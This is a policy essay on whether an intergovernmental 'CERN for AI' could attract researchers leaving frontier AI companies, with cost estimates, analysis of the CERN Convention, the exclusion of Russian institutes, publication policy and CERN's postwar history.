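Google once offered much of what a public laboratory would promise. The Los Angeles Times reports that researchers thought of it as a place where they could follow their own interests almost as freely as in a university, with better pay and more resources. Staff at Google Brain, one of its two AI laboratories, received credits to buy time on chips in an internal market, where the price moved with demand. Goldie remembers colleagues pooling their credits and borrowing from people who were on holiday or asleep. Then ChatGPT appeared, and in 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind to catch up. Google's priority became large language models and, later, models that write code.

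Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who worked with Jumper on AlphaFold, followed a similar path. By the time they decided to join him at Anthropic in 2026, Adler was working on Google's coding effort and Pritzel on training AI systems, according to Love and colleagues. They may have been happy with the change. But if scientists like them moved because the company's priorities changed, a laboratory with a long-term programme in biology or mathematics could offer them work that is now harder to do at a company.

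Freedom to publish should be another advantage, since frontier companies keep most of their important methods secret. Scientists in other fields have accepted lower pay for it. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that employers who let them do and publish science tended to offer lower salaries. Comparing offers to the same person separates the value of the job from the ability of the scientist. The Centre for Future Generations says that academics moved to AI companies largely to test ideas at a scale universities can't afford. That is plausible, but the companies that offered more compute also offered more money, so we can't tell from the moves alone which mattered more. We also can't infer from Stern's result how much pay AI researchers would give up today, when the gap is far larger than it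 was for biologists.

The existing designs do not promise complete openness. The Centre wants openness "where responsible" and security where necessary. The *Blueprint* suggests sharing findings regularly among members, but it also expects the partnership to have industrial secrets of its own to protect. A researcher who left a company to publish might therefore have to sign another confidentiality agreement.

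### Colleagues

Researchers follow other researchers. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that one or two key hires can attract more, while a major departure can set off others. The most sought-after people also know which ideas are worth pursuing and how to run very large experiments, and a new institution could not learn this from published papers.

Money does not quickly produce a critical mass of leading researchers. The *Blueprint* observes that Meta appears to have struggled to reach the frontier despite plenty of compute and data, partly because it lacked one. A new laboratory would have the same problem and less money to spend on it. Recruiting whole teams would help, as would the conditional acceptances described earlier.

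The *Blueprint* counts 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning as having ties to countries other than the United States and China, and suggests that these countries could "call home" many of them. But the count includes anyone who comes from or works in one of these countries, so a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California would qualify. The Centre's retention figures are less encouraging. About 71% of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe still work there, and more than 13% have left for the United States. Many of those who left could probably be persuaded to consider returning, but their nationality does not show how many would accept an offer.

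### Two designs for the laboratory

The Centre for Future Generations has the most detailed design. Its 2024 report proposes three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches to trustworthy AI. One might combine neural networks with logical reasoning, another might build systems with mathematical proofs that they stay within set limits, and a third could study mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. The Centre does not want Europe to copy the American companies, because they have years of secret know-how and will keep better infrastructure.

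The Centre's 2025 blueprint divides the work into two tracks. One would fund outside teams on the model of ARPA, the American agency that gives its programme directors wide freedom to do so. The other would employ researchers in-house, where they could work closely together and keep sensitive results secure. The in-house track matters more for someone who wants to leave a company, because universities or firms would employ most of the people on the outside teams. A board of member states would oversee the institution, and independent experts would check that its work served its mission.

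This design would give researchers more choice over what they study than most of Google's staff now have. But the leadership would divide the compute among the programmes, so a team could still lose its share to another, much as Shazeer's did. The Centre also wants the institution to train large models and license technology. If these brought in much of its income, researchers could face the commercial pressure they had left behind.

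The *Blueprint* has a more competitive aim. It proposes that "AI bridge powers", countries with strong research but too little compute to stay at the frontier alone, build frontier models together at a few core sites, with smaller exploratory projects alongside a few very large ones. It treats responsible development as a way to attract talent, and argues that many researchers are uneasy about opaque and unaccountable companies. The letters and resignations show that this unease is real, but researchers who joined a project that competes at the frontier would still be in the race.

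### What 500 researchers would cost

To estimate roughly how much of the budget would go on people, suppose a laboratory employs 500 researchers for three years and buys one computing campus of the kind the Centre for Future Generations describes. The campus would have 40,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", a fifth of the Centre's full plan. In 2024 the Centre thought one such campus could train systems on the scale of those the leading companies were then developing.

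A fifth of the Centre's estimates comes to €5.4 billion: €2.6 billion for the chips, €1 billion for the connections between them, €1.3 billion for buildings and cooling, and €0.5 billion for energy and operations. The table adds three levels of pay. The lowest, €150,000 including pension and insurance, is an assumed cost for a scientist at a well-paid European public laboratory. The middle level is the Centre's figure, which it chose with competition from companies in mind. The highest adds an assumed €2 million a year in cash to replace the shares that a sought-after researcher would lose.

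| Cost per researcher per year | Pay over three years | Compute over three years | Total | Pay as a share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €150,000 | €0.2 billion | €5.4 billion | €5.6 billion | 4% |
| €500,000 | €0.8 billion | €5.4 billion | €6.2 billion | 12% |
| €2.5 million | €3.8 billion | €5.4 billion | €9.2 billion | 41% |

Compute is the largest item at every level of pay. Each researcher would have to earn €3.6 million a year before salaries cost as much as compute. Doubling the lowest salary would add only about €225 million over three years, so the uncertainty about public pay makes little difference to the total. The table leaves out engineers and support staff, whom a laboratory would also need.

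The Centre's full institution, with 200,000 superchips and 3,000 staff, would cost €31.5 billion over three years, which it rounds to €30–35 billion. The example would cost 18–29% of that. Both sums are small compared with what the companies spend. The *Blueprint* cites an expectation that American companies would spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. The Centre's plan would cost roughly 4% of that amount per year, and the most expensive version of the example about 1%.

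These figures use 2024 chip prices, and the hardware would need replacing after some years. Even so, the calculation suggests that governments that could afford the compute could also afford competitive salaries, so the obstacle to high pay would be political.

### What the European Union has funded

The European Union has so far put much more money into computers than into research posts. In 2024 the Centre described an €800 million investment over three years in AI infrastructure for EuroHPC, the partnership that buys Europe's public supercomputers. At the time, Microsoft was spending $19 billion a quarter on data centres.

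The plans have since become much larger. In November 2025 the *Blueprint* listed JUPITER, a German supercomputer already running with 24,000 AI chips, and Alice Recoque, a French one due in 2026. It also forecast five "AI gigafactories" by 2027, each a data centre with more than 100,000 specialised chips. It put the EU's commitments to these projects at more than €20 billion.

If all five gigafactories are built to that plan, they will hold over 500,000 chips. The Centre's proposed institution would have 400,000, counting two per superchip. Europe may therefore end up with about as much hardware as the Centre wanted, but no laboratory like the one it proposed. Somebody who resigned from a frontier company could perhaps apply to a gigafactory for computing time, but not for a job as a researcher.

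RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is closer to a research institution. The European Commission launched a pilot in November 2025 with about €107 million. RAISE is a virtual institute that brings together computing, data and funding for scientists who stay at their own institutions. The whole pilot budget would pay the 500 researchers in the example for about 17 months at the lowest salary, with nothing left for compute.

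### Would researchers join a laboratory that lags behind?

Many researchers want to work where the field is moving fastest. According to Axios, top researchers weigh a company's prospects of leading the field, along with money and computing power. Chatham House's warning about public bodies that lag behind rests on the same idea.

A public laboratory would probably fall behind on general-purpose models. The *Blueprint* projects that the hardware for the leading training cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. The chips and connections in the example cost €3.6 billion (roughly $4 billion), which would buy about 70% of the leading cluster in 2026 but only about 20% of the one in 2028. The *Blueprint* cautions that such projections are unreliable, and most of the other forecasts it cites are higher.

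It argues that careful choices can make up for some of the missing money, citing DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. It adds that a partnership that never reached the frontier would still produce useful data, infrastructure and trained people. Those are good reasons for a government to pay for the project, but they give a scientist who already has frontier-scale compute little reason to move.

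The people who left Google are better evidence that a laboratory can attract researchers even if it lags behind. Dai, Goldie and McGrath all joined far smaller start-ups where they could concentrate on a problem that mattered to them. The UK AI Security Institute has also hired from frontier companies, although it doesn't train frontier models. People who want to leave the race presumably care less about winning it, and a laboratory that is well behind on general models can still be the best place in the world to study one subject.

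The minimum compute such a laboratory would need depends on the subject. Theory needs the least. Safety research varies. The Centre for Future Generations thinks further progress in mechanistic interpretability will take large amounts of compute, but McGrath works on it at Goodfire, a start-up. Outlook Business reports that Arthur Conmy, a senior research engineer at Google, left for Anthropic in 2026 to work on safety, so even safety researchers may prefer to be where the newest models are. The compute needed for AI for science is also hard to judge. AlphaFold solved a specific problem, but its best-known creator has now chosen a company that builds general models, perhaps because he expects these to do more for science.

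A laboratory that concentrated on theory, parts of safety research and selected scientific problems might manage with a tenth of the compute in the example. That would be about 8,000 chips, a third of the number already in JUPITER, although JUPITER's chips are older and less powerful. Compute would then cost around €0.5 billion over three years, and the whole laboratory would cost about €0.8 billion at the lowest salary or €4.3 billion if it replaced researchers' shares. At company rates, pay would be the largest expense, and the member states would have to decide how much to spend on hiring people from the companies rather than from universities.

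## What intergovernmental status adds, and where neutrality breaks

Any rich institution could offer researchers good pay and their own compute. A treaty can add promises that the institution's leaders cannot easily take back. Google pledged not to build AI for weapons after the Maven protests of 2018, but dropped the pledge from its principles in February 2025. Governments can also redirect public institutes. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A charity is harder for a government to redirect, but its trustees can often change its purposes and its donors can stop giving.

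An intergovernmental organisation answers to several states under a treaty that makes it a separate legal entity. Most proposals are modelled on CERN, whose founding treaty is short enough to check against what someone leaving a frontier company would need.

### The CERN Convention

European governments signed CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* in July 1953, and it came into force in September 1954. An amendment takes effect only when every member state has accepted it in writing, so neither a director nor any single government can change the laboratory's purpose alone.

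Under Article II, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or make them generally available. For an engineer who objects to weapons contracts, such a ban is worth much more than a company policy. But it covers only what CERN does. Armies may use anything CERN publishes, and they would have more use for a better way to train AI models than for a measurement of the Higgs boson.

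Under Article VI, staff may not take instructions from any government, and the member states promise not to try to influence them. A researcher could cite the treaty to refuse a request from their own country's defence ministry. But the article protects staff only from governments acting alone, because the member states together run the laboratory through its Council, where they approve its programmes and budget and appoint the Director-General.

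Each state has one vote in the Council, however much it pays. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority and the most important ones need two thirds. Chatham House thinks that this stops any single member from abusing its position and that a broad membership makes capture by companies harder. But members pay in proportion to national income. If the United States joined a body made up of the European Union's members, Britain, Canada and Japan on these terms, it would pay roughly half the bill, judging by national output in 2025, and have one vote in 31. The Council can cap a member's share, but then the others have to pay more. Congress seems very unlikely to agree to either arrangement without asking for extra influence.

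The formula does make funding dependable. Hoos and Irgens credit the treaty with funding that has outlasted ordinary political horizons, sometimes by decades. The system is also somewhat flexible. CERN waived Ukraine's entire contribution for the year, and the other members covered the shortfall in proportion to their own shares (CERN, 2026).

A member state that gives notice leaves CERN at the end of the following financial year, so the laboratory has between one and two years to prepare. CERN survived the departures of Yugoslavia in 1961 and Spain in 1969, and Spain later rejoined. An AI laboratory that got half its budget from one country might not survive that country's departure, but the same notice period would give its researchers longer to find new jobs than the 60 days that an H-1B visa allows.

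### Staff, taxes and visas

Under Article IX of its Convention, CERN has legal personality in its member states, so it can act in law under its own name. The Convention leaves privileges and immunities to separate agreements. The agreement with Switzerland dates from June 1955 and the one with France from September 1965, according to the Dutch government's legal database (Overheid.nl, 2007). CERN has said that for decades these two host states were the only ones that had officially granted it basic powers such as signing contracts and owning property. A protocol later extended those powers to other countries.

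The protocol also helps individuals. According to CERN (2007), it exempts staff and their families from immigration restrictions, exempts staff's CERN pay from national income tax, and gives staff immunity from the courts for what they do in their jobs. But Sweden joined in 2020 with a reservation limiting the tax exemption for its own citizens and residents (Overheid.nl, *Protocol on the privileges and immunities*, 2004).

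The immigration exemption could matter more than the money to an AI researcher on a work visa, because it would let them settle in the host country without a company's sponsorship. But Article III leaves each member's laws on entry, residence and departure in force, so even if China joined, the treaty would not require it to return a passport to an engineer at DeepSeek.

The tax exemption would make a public salary go further, though it could not replace shares worth millions. It also has limits, and the *CERN Official Taxation Case* (1996) concerned a Swiss dispute over whether it covered a surtax on an official's housing subsidy. Switzerland's *Host State Ordinance* (2007) states the general principle that privileges exist so that the institution can do its work, not to benefit the people who hold them.

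In principle, immunity could block a trade-secrets suit by a researcher's former employer over work done for the laboratory. But American courts would have little reason to respect that immunity unless the United States had joined, and a laboratory that sheltered people with stolen methods would quickly lose the companies' cooperation.

Some of these benefits don't require a treaty. Switzerland can also exempt the staff of "quasi-governmental" international organisations from tax on their salaries and from its entry and residence rules, so a well-connected foundation in Geneva might offer much the same personal terms as CERN. The main advantage of a treaty is that it makes the mission, the budget and the ban on military work hard to change.

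### Russia and CERN

Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member. On 8 March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations. Later that month it stopped accepting new people from Russian and Belarusian institutes. In June the Council considered CERN's *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), a resolution declaring the Council's intention to end the agreement with Russia when it expired. The resolution also describes scientific collaboration across borders as "a driver for peace". CERN (2023) confirmed the decision on 15 December 2023. Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024, and cooperation with Russia ended on 30 November 2024.

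The number of people affected depends on the date of the count. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Shortly before the deadline, Swissinfo's *CERN to expel 500 Russian scientists from November 30* reported that around 500 would have to stop collaborating and that around 100 had joined institutes outside Russia. The Swiss Times' *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024) reported that fewer than 350 were still attached to a Russian institute, most of them living outside Geneva.

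CERN excluded people by employer, not nationality, so a Russian physicist with a post at a German university could stay but one with a post in Moscow could not. Like most of CERN's visitors, those from Russian institutes were employed by their home institutes and had no other tie to the laboratory. When that tie ended, those living near Geneva also lost their visas. Some had signed statements against their government, so going back was dangerous. Physics Today reports that colleagues spent two and a half years helping people find new affiliations, and about 90 succeeded. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave, with a year's access to CERN's data to finish their theses.

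For an international AI laboratory, visiting posts and grants to outside teams are cheaper than permanent jobs, but they put researchers at risk of losing their positions or funding whenever their home country falls out with the member states. Someone who has given up a career at a frontier company would be much safer as an employee of the laboratory.

The Council treated one Russian institute differently, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, north of Moscow. JINR is itself an intergovernmental organisation and has a separate agreement with CERN. In June 2024, 13 of the 23 member states voted to end this agreement, three short of the two-thirds majority needed, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024). Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* found that only Hungary clearly opposed ending it, while many other states abstained. The agreement survived,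 but CERN still accepts no new people from JINR.

Some physicists hoped that JINR could give Russian scientists a neutral affiliation through which to keep working at CERN. But Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute and is close to President Putin, forbade his staff to take JINR affiliations. He called the break with CERN a "gift" because it brought trained specialists home. Governments in an AI race might be just as pleased to get their researchers back.

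JINR also shows that a charter and equal membership on paper don't stop one country from dominating an institute. It has 16 member states, and its charter allows the use of its results only for peaceful purposes, but Physics Today reports that nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its employees come from Russia. Hryn'ova (2026), in *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe*, argues that JINR helps to train specialists and develop technology for the arms industry in Dubna, where Raduga designs cruise missiles. She is a Ukrainian physicist at CERN who has campaigned against the institute, though she relies heavily on JINR's own research plans and a book co-written by Dubna's first mayor. CERN's spokesman answered such criticism only in general terms, saying that all of CERN's collaborations are peaceful. Even if Hryn'ova overstates JINR's part in the missile programme,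 the budget and staffing figures show that Russia dominates the institute.

CERN is neutral among its own members, but it did not stay neutral when most of them opposed Russia, a non-member, and I suspect few Ukrainians would have wanted it to. It had already suspended cooperation with Yugoslavia in 1993, during the wars there.

An AI laboratory with mostly Western members would probably cut off Chinese institutes in a war over Taiwan, and any Chinese researcher thinking of joining would know it.

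### Switzerland and the European Union

The host country also matters. European governments put CERN in Switzerland partly because the country was neutral. When Ursula von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI" in 2025, Switzerland was not guaranteed a place in it. A European Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the initiative was normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic. The Swiss communications ministry said there were no concrete discussions about taking part.

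Swiss universities had regained access to the EU's research programmes that January, after years of difficult relations. But the EU already excludes non-members from some projects in fields it considers strategic, such as cyber security. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, feared it might do the same with AI. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations was more hopeful, because nobody had yet chosen the locations. In November 2025 Switzerland and the EU signed an agreement on research programmes, which makes complete exclusion less likely.

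An EU project can do excellent research without being neutral. EU members share a trade policy and want to depend less on American technology, so a scientist from outside Europe might reasonably see the project as another competitor. A new treaty could include countries outside the EU from the start. CERN and three other European research organisations, in molecular biology, astronomy and neutron science, offered their governance experience as a foundation for this in EMBL's *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025).

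### CERN's agreement with Mistral

On 15 October 2026 CERN announced a long-term partnership with Mistral, the French AI company. CNA reports that the two plan to build a "Large Physics Model" called Flare, which will learn from billions of simulated particle collisions instead of text. It should replace some of the specialised programs CERN uses to identify particles. The agreement is a statement of intent, and neither side gave a budget or a timetable.

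CERN has good scientific reasons for this. It expects ten times as many collisions after its accelerator upgrade, due around 2030. Business Today's *Unlocking universe secrets* explains that physicists now pass their data through a chain of separate algorithms, while a single model could learn from the whole chain. CERN had already made such partnerships a goal in the AI strategy it approved in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *CERN unveils AI strategy to advance research and operations*.

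Mistral gets access to one of the world's largest scientific datasets and the prestige of working with CERN while it tries to catch up with American and Chinese rivals, though a model of particle collisions probably won't make its chatbots much better. Mistral also has customers that CERN could not serve itself: The Decoder's *Luxembourg partners with Mistral AI to bring artificial intelligence to government* describes a deal that includes the country's defence ministry. None of this appears to break the Convention, because CERN is doing physics and says it wants to share the results.

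CERN's experience shows how difficult it would be for an AI laboratory to keep its distance from the companies in the race. CERN mainly does particle physics, yet it still found one of those companies to be its most useful partner. An AI laboratory would need chips, models and engineers from such companies every day. Someone who joined it to get away from the race could end up on a joint project with a frontier company, so the founding treaty would need rules about partners as well as about the laboratory's own work.

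### Publish or keep secret

CERN has a duty to publish its results, which suits particle physics because nobody sells them. An AI laboratory with the same duty would give its discoveries to every frontier company at once, and the companies would not have to share anything in return. For example, Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the first GPT model, released the following year.

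Publishing only safety research would reduce the problem but not remove it. In 2022, Anthropic researchers trying to understand how language models work described "induction heads", parts of a model that find an earlier pattern in a text and continue it. Later that year, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues used a test based on induction heads to help design a faster kind of language model. A laboratory that studied how AI models work internally would produce more findings that others could use this way, and could not always tell in advance which ones would speed up the race.

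Secrecy would prevent outsiders from checking the laboratory's claims about which systems are dangerous, so governments would have to trust the laboratory much as they now have to trust the companies. Researchers would have fewer publications to show a future employer. Member states might also suspect that some of them were seeing more than others.

American export law would also make it harder for a secretive laboratory to be international. The law generally does not apply to published information, or to research that scientists intend to publish. But if a laboratory kept its methods secret and some of them came from the United States, it might need a licence to share them with a Chinese colleague.

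The laboratory will have to keep some secrets if it is to test the companies' best models. Chatham House points out that a proper evaluation may require a copy of the model, which could leak before anyone has tested it adequately. Chatham House thinks some research on the inner workings of models would raise this problem less often, because that research may not need the latest models.

A sensible treaty would probably make publication the rule and allow narrow exceptions, such as a company's confidential data or a method that makes dangerous models much cheaper to train. Independent scientists could review each exception and set a date to reconsider it. This would be far easier for a laboratory that worked only on testing, verification and the theory of AI safety, because it would have relatively little to withhold. A laboratory that trained frontier models would have to decide almost every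 week whether to publish something.

### Who could join

Under the CERN Convention, a new member needs the consent of every existing member. Joining takes years even for a friendly country. Lithuania became an associate member in 2018 and applied for full membership in September 2026. According to tv3.lt's *Sinkevičius ir ministrai su CERN vadovu aptarė Lietuvos siekį*, the Council should decide in March 2027 whether to begin the process. If an AI laboratory copied the rule, any founding member could keep out China or the United States.

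Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, would start with the United States and China. They propose merging leading American and Chinese companies, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, and giving the new laboratory the best pay and the most compute in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country.

Two countries that agree to build fewer missiles can spend the money on something better. But Goldstein and Salib think neither would agree to give up advanced AI, because that would also mean giving up new medicines and economic growth. Software costs almost nothing to copy, though, so a country that shares its best model lets its rival catch up immediately. Either side could still share an inferior model and keep a better one secret, a problem the joint laboratory is meant to solve by staying ahead of everyone else.

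This plan works only if nobody secretly overtakes the international body, and a government that distrusted the other would have strong reason to try. The plan therefore still needs a way to check for hidden projects. If it succeeded, researchers could work at the frontier without helping one country against the other, but if it failed, they would be helping each against the other. Neither government appears to have taken up the idea.

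Access to chips would be an immediate obstacle. Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to have roughly equal amounts of compute for running the models, but since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of its older high-end chips to approved Chinese customers, but that is still a long way from equal shares.

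Export controls could affect even a laboratory with no Chinese members. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting chip exports to most of the world, with exemptions for 18 close partners. Switzerland was not one of them, so it looked as though a large AI laboratory in Geneva might need US permission to buy its computers, even if it had immunity from Swiss courts. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

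The other international bodies under discussion require much less of their members and offer much less to researchers. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Its stated aims were mainly to coordinate development and governance and to help poorer countries get access to AI. The original proposal did not centre on a research laboratory, and it is unclear how far China has got in setting the organisation up. American researchers would also wonder how independent an organisation in Shanghai could be, as Chinese researchers would about one in California.

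Switzerland's International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) is a more modest project that GCSP lists among those drawing on the CERN analogy. The Swiss government launched it in January 2024 with the country's two federal institutes of technology. It connects existing institutions and gives researchers in poorer countries access to supercomputers. This work is useful and politically much easier than founding a laboratory, but such a network mainly supports people who already have jobs elsewhere.

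Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Beijing calls it the China–US AI Dialogue in its statement. The next exchange was due by November. The dialogue is a forum for officials and has no posts for scientists, though the two governments could eventually use it to negotiate a shared institution.

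### Whether inspectors should come first

Some people who worry about the race think governments should set up an inspection agency before any laboratory. They argue that the world already knows enough to forbid the most dangerous kinds of development, and mainly lacks the political will and means of enforcement. They also argue that a new laboratory would not stop the companies. Unless the companies paused, it would start years behind them, and trying to catch up would make it one more competitor. They therefore want states to agree on limits first, and then create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check compliance.

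This is persuasive as an account of what would slow the race. The usual reply is that rules written without good research can be useless or harmful. Frazier gives the example of car regulators, who for decades learned about dangerous designs mainly from accident reports, which often left out the cause. Rules improved after American insurers paid for systematic crash tests. The institute that runs these tests still relies on a core group of fewer than ten engineers and scientists. But Frazier thinks a CERN for AI is unlikely to work in practice, and he prefers a panel that regularly assesses existing research.

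A better reply is that inspectors need tools. Nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm, without seeing a company's secrets, that it has stopped a large training run or is not hiding one in another data centre. Scientists have to develop and test such methods, and a laboratory that belonged to neither side would be a good place for that work. The nuclear example also supports the argument less well than it first appears to. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty that its inspectors now help to enforce, and it has its own laboratories near Vienna to analyse the samples they collect.

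An inspection agency for AI would need similar laboratories, and the people best qualified to work in them would be those who have run large training jobs at frontier companies. The agency would have room for far fewer of them than CERN has for physicists, but their work would be badly needed during the race, and the companies have little reason to fund it.

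## International physics laboratories and weapons work after 1945

CERN opened nine years after the bombing of Hiroshima, under a treaty that ruled out military work, so one might suppose that it gave physicists a way out of building bombs. Nikhef's *CERN* (2024), an anniversary article from the Dutch institute for particle physics, begins CERN's history with the atomic bombs and with physicists who realised after 1945 how dangerous their knowledge could be.

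Historians who have studied CERN's founding give more weight to motives other than offering physicists a way out of weapons work. The best-known early CERN leaders who had worked on the bomb had stopped that work years before they came to Geneva. Some physicists at Dubna, CERN's counterpart in the communist bloc, went home to build a bomb.

### What the founders wanted

In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded a UNESCO conference in Florence to support regional research centres. In February 1952, after signing a provisional agreement, European delegates sent him a message, which CERN has kept, crediting him with fathering the project. Herwig Schopper (2005), a former head of the laboratory, thinks this is a little generous because Rabi essentially summed up earlier European efforts (*Cern's Early History Revisited*). In a letter under the same title, Khan (2005) mentions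 that Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in December 1949 to stop physicists leaving for North America.

The historian John Krige (2004) writes in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* that the founders wanted to restore European physics, reverse the loss of its best people to the United States and help to unite the continent. Hoos and his colleagues now express similar hopes for European AI. Pestre (1984), in *The European organisation for nuclear research (CENR)*, attributes the project's success partly to physicists and scientific administrators whose belief in Europe was stronger than the political differences between their countries. It also helped that no European country could afford such a laboratory alone.

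One of CERN's founders recalled in the CERN Courier that the military use of physics had brought secrecy, and that the pioneers wanted to make communication completely free again. But physicists who opposed secrecy did not necessarily object to weapons.

Guilt may also have played a part, at least among the Americans. In an interview, Lew Kowarski, one of CERN's founders, agreed that men like Rabi and Robert Oppenheimer felt guilty after the war, and he saw American support for European physics as one way to atone (*Lew Kowarski*, Weiner, 1971). But neither man moved to Geneva, and Rabi went on to chair the committee of scientists that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, which made the country's nuclear weapons.

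### Why CERN had no reactor

Rabi's model was Brookhaven, a laboratory on Long Island that nine American universities ran together. Brookhaven had a large accelerator and a nuclear reactor, and many Europeans hoped to get both, but Rabi insisted on accelerators only. According to Krige, he thought a reactor would ruin the collaboration because governments associated reactors with atomic power, and each would want to protect its own programme and private arrangements with Washington.

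Germany was another reason not to build a reactor at CERN. The Allies still banned applied nuclear physics and reactor construction in Germany, but the State Department wanted West Germany back in European science as part of its plan to rebuild the continent against communism. Krige adds in *Cern's Early History Revisited* that the French were promoting a reactor, which would have kept the Germans out.

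Kowarski told Weiner that physicists faced a dilemma. Governments would pay generously only for science that seemed connected with the bomb, but whatever was really close to the bomb became a national secret. The physicists said, truthfully, that their accelerators had nothing to do with weapons, but politicians assumed they were saying so because they had to. Kowarski admitted that the scientists understood this and did not mind the confusion, since it helped them get money.

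Leaving out the reactor made CERN politically possible, but it also meant the laboratory had no obvious work for reactor or bomb experts. An accelerator engineer from a national atomic programme could continue the same work in Geneva, while a bomb designer would have had to change fields.

### Where CERN's early leaders came from

The table gives the dates for four people who led CERN or helped to build it.

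| Physicist | Bomb or atomic work | When it ended | Arrival at CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felix Bloch | Los Alamos, briefly | 1943 | 1954, as first Director-General |
| Victor Weisskopf | Los Alamos, theoretical division | By 1946 | 1961, as Director-General |
| John Adams | Accelerators at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre | 1953 | 1953, to help build the main accelerator |
| Lew Kowarski | Reactors in the Canadian and French programmes | 1952–54 | 1952, part-time |

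Bloch disliked the military atmosphere at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs. He soon left for Harvard, where he continued war work on ways of defeating enemy radar. After 1945 he was a professor at Stanford, and he returned there after leading CERN for about a year. Krige presents Bloch's appointment at CERN as the return of a distinguished European emigrant, which fits the founders' worry about lost talent.

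Weisskopf stayed at Los Alamos until after the war and then became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1950 he and 11 other physicists publicly urged the United States to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first. He took over CERN about 15 years after leaving Los Alamos.

Both men left weapons work for universities. Many of their colleagues at Los Alamos did the same in 1945 and 1946, when CERN did not yet exist and American physics departments were eager to hire them. Edoardo Amaldi, who later ran the provisional CERN, instead changed subjects within the same laboratory in wartime Rome. By his own account, his group gave up fission research for a safer subject in 1941 because they feared the government would ask them to use it for the war.

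Only Kowarski's career looks much like an exit through CERN. In Paris before the war, he helped Frédéric Joliot-Curie show that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. He fled to England in 1940, built Canada's first reactor during the war, and then directed the construction of France's first reactor, which started up in 1948. In 1950 the French government dismissed Joliot-Curie, a Communist, as head of its atomic energy commission. Kowarski was known as Joliot-Curie's ally, and his prospects at the commission had never been very good. He told Weiner that he nearly went to Australia in 1950 and nearly became an American scientist in 1951.

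European experts began planning CERN in detail in May 1951. Kowarski argued that the people designing the accelerators would need someone else to plan the rest of the institution, and he cheerfully admitted that he was also creating a job for himself. A year later the member states' delegates gave him that job by seven votes out of nine. CERN paid him 40% of a salary while he went on building a second French reactor. France's atomic energy commission then used his part-time post as a reason to take away some of his duties, and in 1954 he and his wife moved to Geneva.

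Even Kowarski's move to CERN was not really a departure from weapons work, because France did not authorise work on a bomb until the end of 1954 and he had career and political reasons for going. But CERN gave him a job after his position in France had become difficult, and he could try it before giving up his old one. A frontier AI company would be unlikely to let a senior engineer try a job at an outside AI laboratory on those terms.

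Adams came to CERN from a national atomic centre, but he had built accelerators there, and he built a bigger one at CERN. In 1961 he returned to a national programme, though a civilian one, to set up Britain's fusion laboratory.

A few famous careers can't show what was typical. Krige's article covers governments and scientific statesmen and doesn't count the physicists who moved from weapons work to CERN. A proper count would need to compare CERN's early staff lists with those of Los Alamos, Harwell and the French commission, and include the engineers and technicians whom nobody has interviewed.

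### What the United States gained

American support for CERN came just as the United States was pulling its own physicists back into weapons work. President Truman announced his backing for the hydrogen bomb in early 1950, a few months before Rabi spoke in Florence. Edward Teller, the bomb's leading advocate, wanted at least a quarter of American physicists to do war work. When the physicist Ernest Lawrence began to mobilise his Berkeley laboratory for the new weapon, Rabi told him and his colleagues that it was "certainly good to see the first team back in". But Rabi's views were mixed, since he and Enrico Fermi had signed an opinion in October 1949 that called the hydrogen bomb an evil thing.

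Krige argues that it suited Washington to have Europeans do basic physics in the open while American physicists returned to weapons. Alan Waterman, head of the National Science Foundation, told a government commission in 1952 that radar, the atomic bomb, jet aircraft and penicillin all drew on discoveries made abroad. A State Department report that Rabi helped write noted that visiting scientists could discreetly find out how good their foreign colleagues were. CERN could also be useful for this.

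The Americans also had a political aim. Physics Today's *American Hegemony and the Postwar Reconstruction of Science in Europe*, a review of a later book by Krige, mentions the American money behind CERN. Krige's book concludes that the United States wanted European science to be apolitical, liberal and inclined towards the West. Kowarski remembered communists in France attacking the project at the time as a branch office of the Pentagon.

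This is good evidence of what American officials wanted, but it does not show that CERN released anybody for weapons work. American particle physics grew quickly in the 1950s, so the country did not have to choose between accelerators and bombs.

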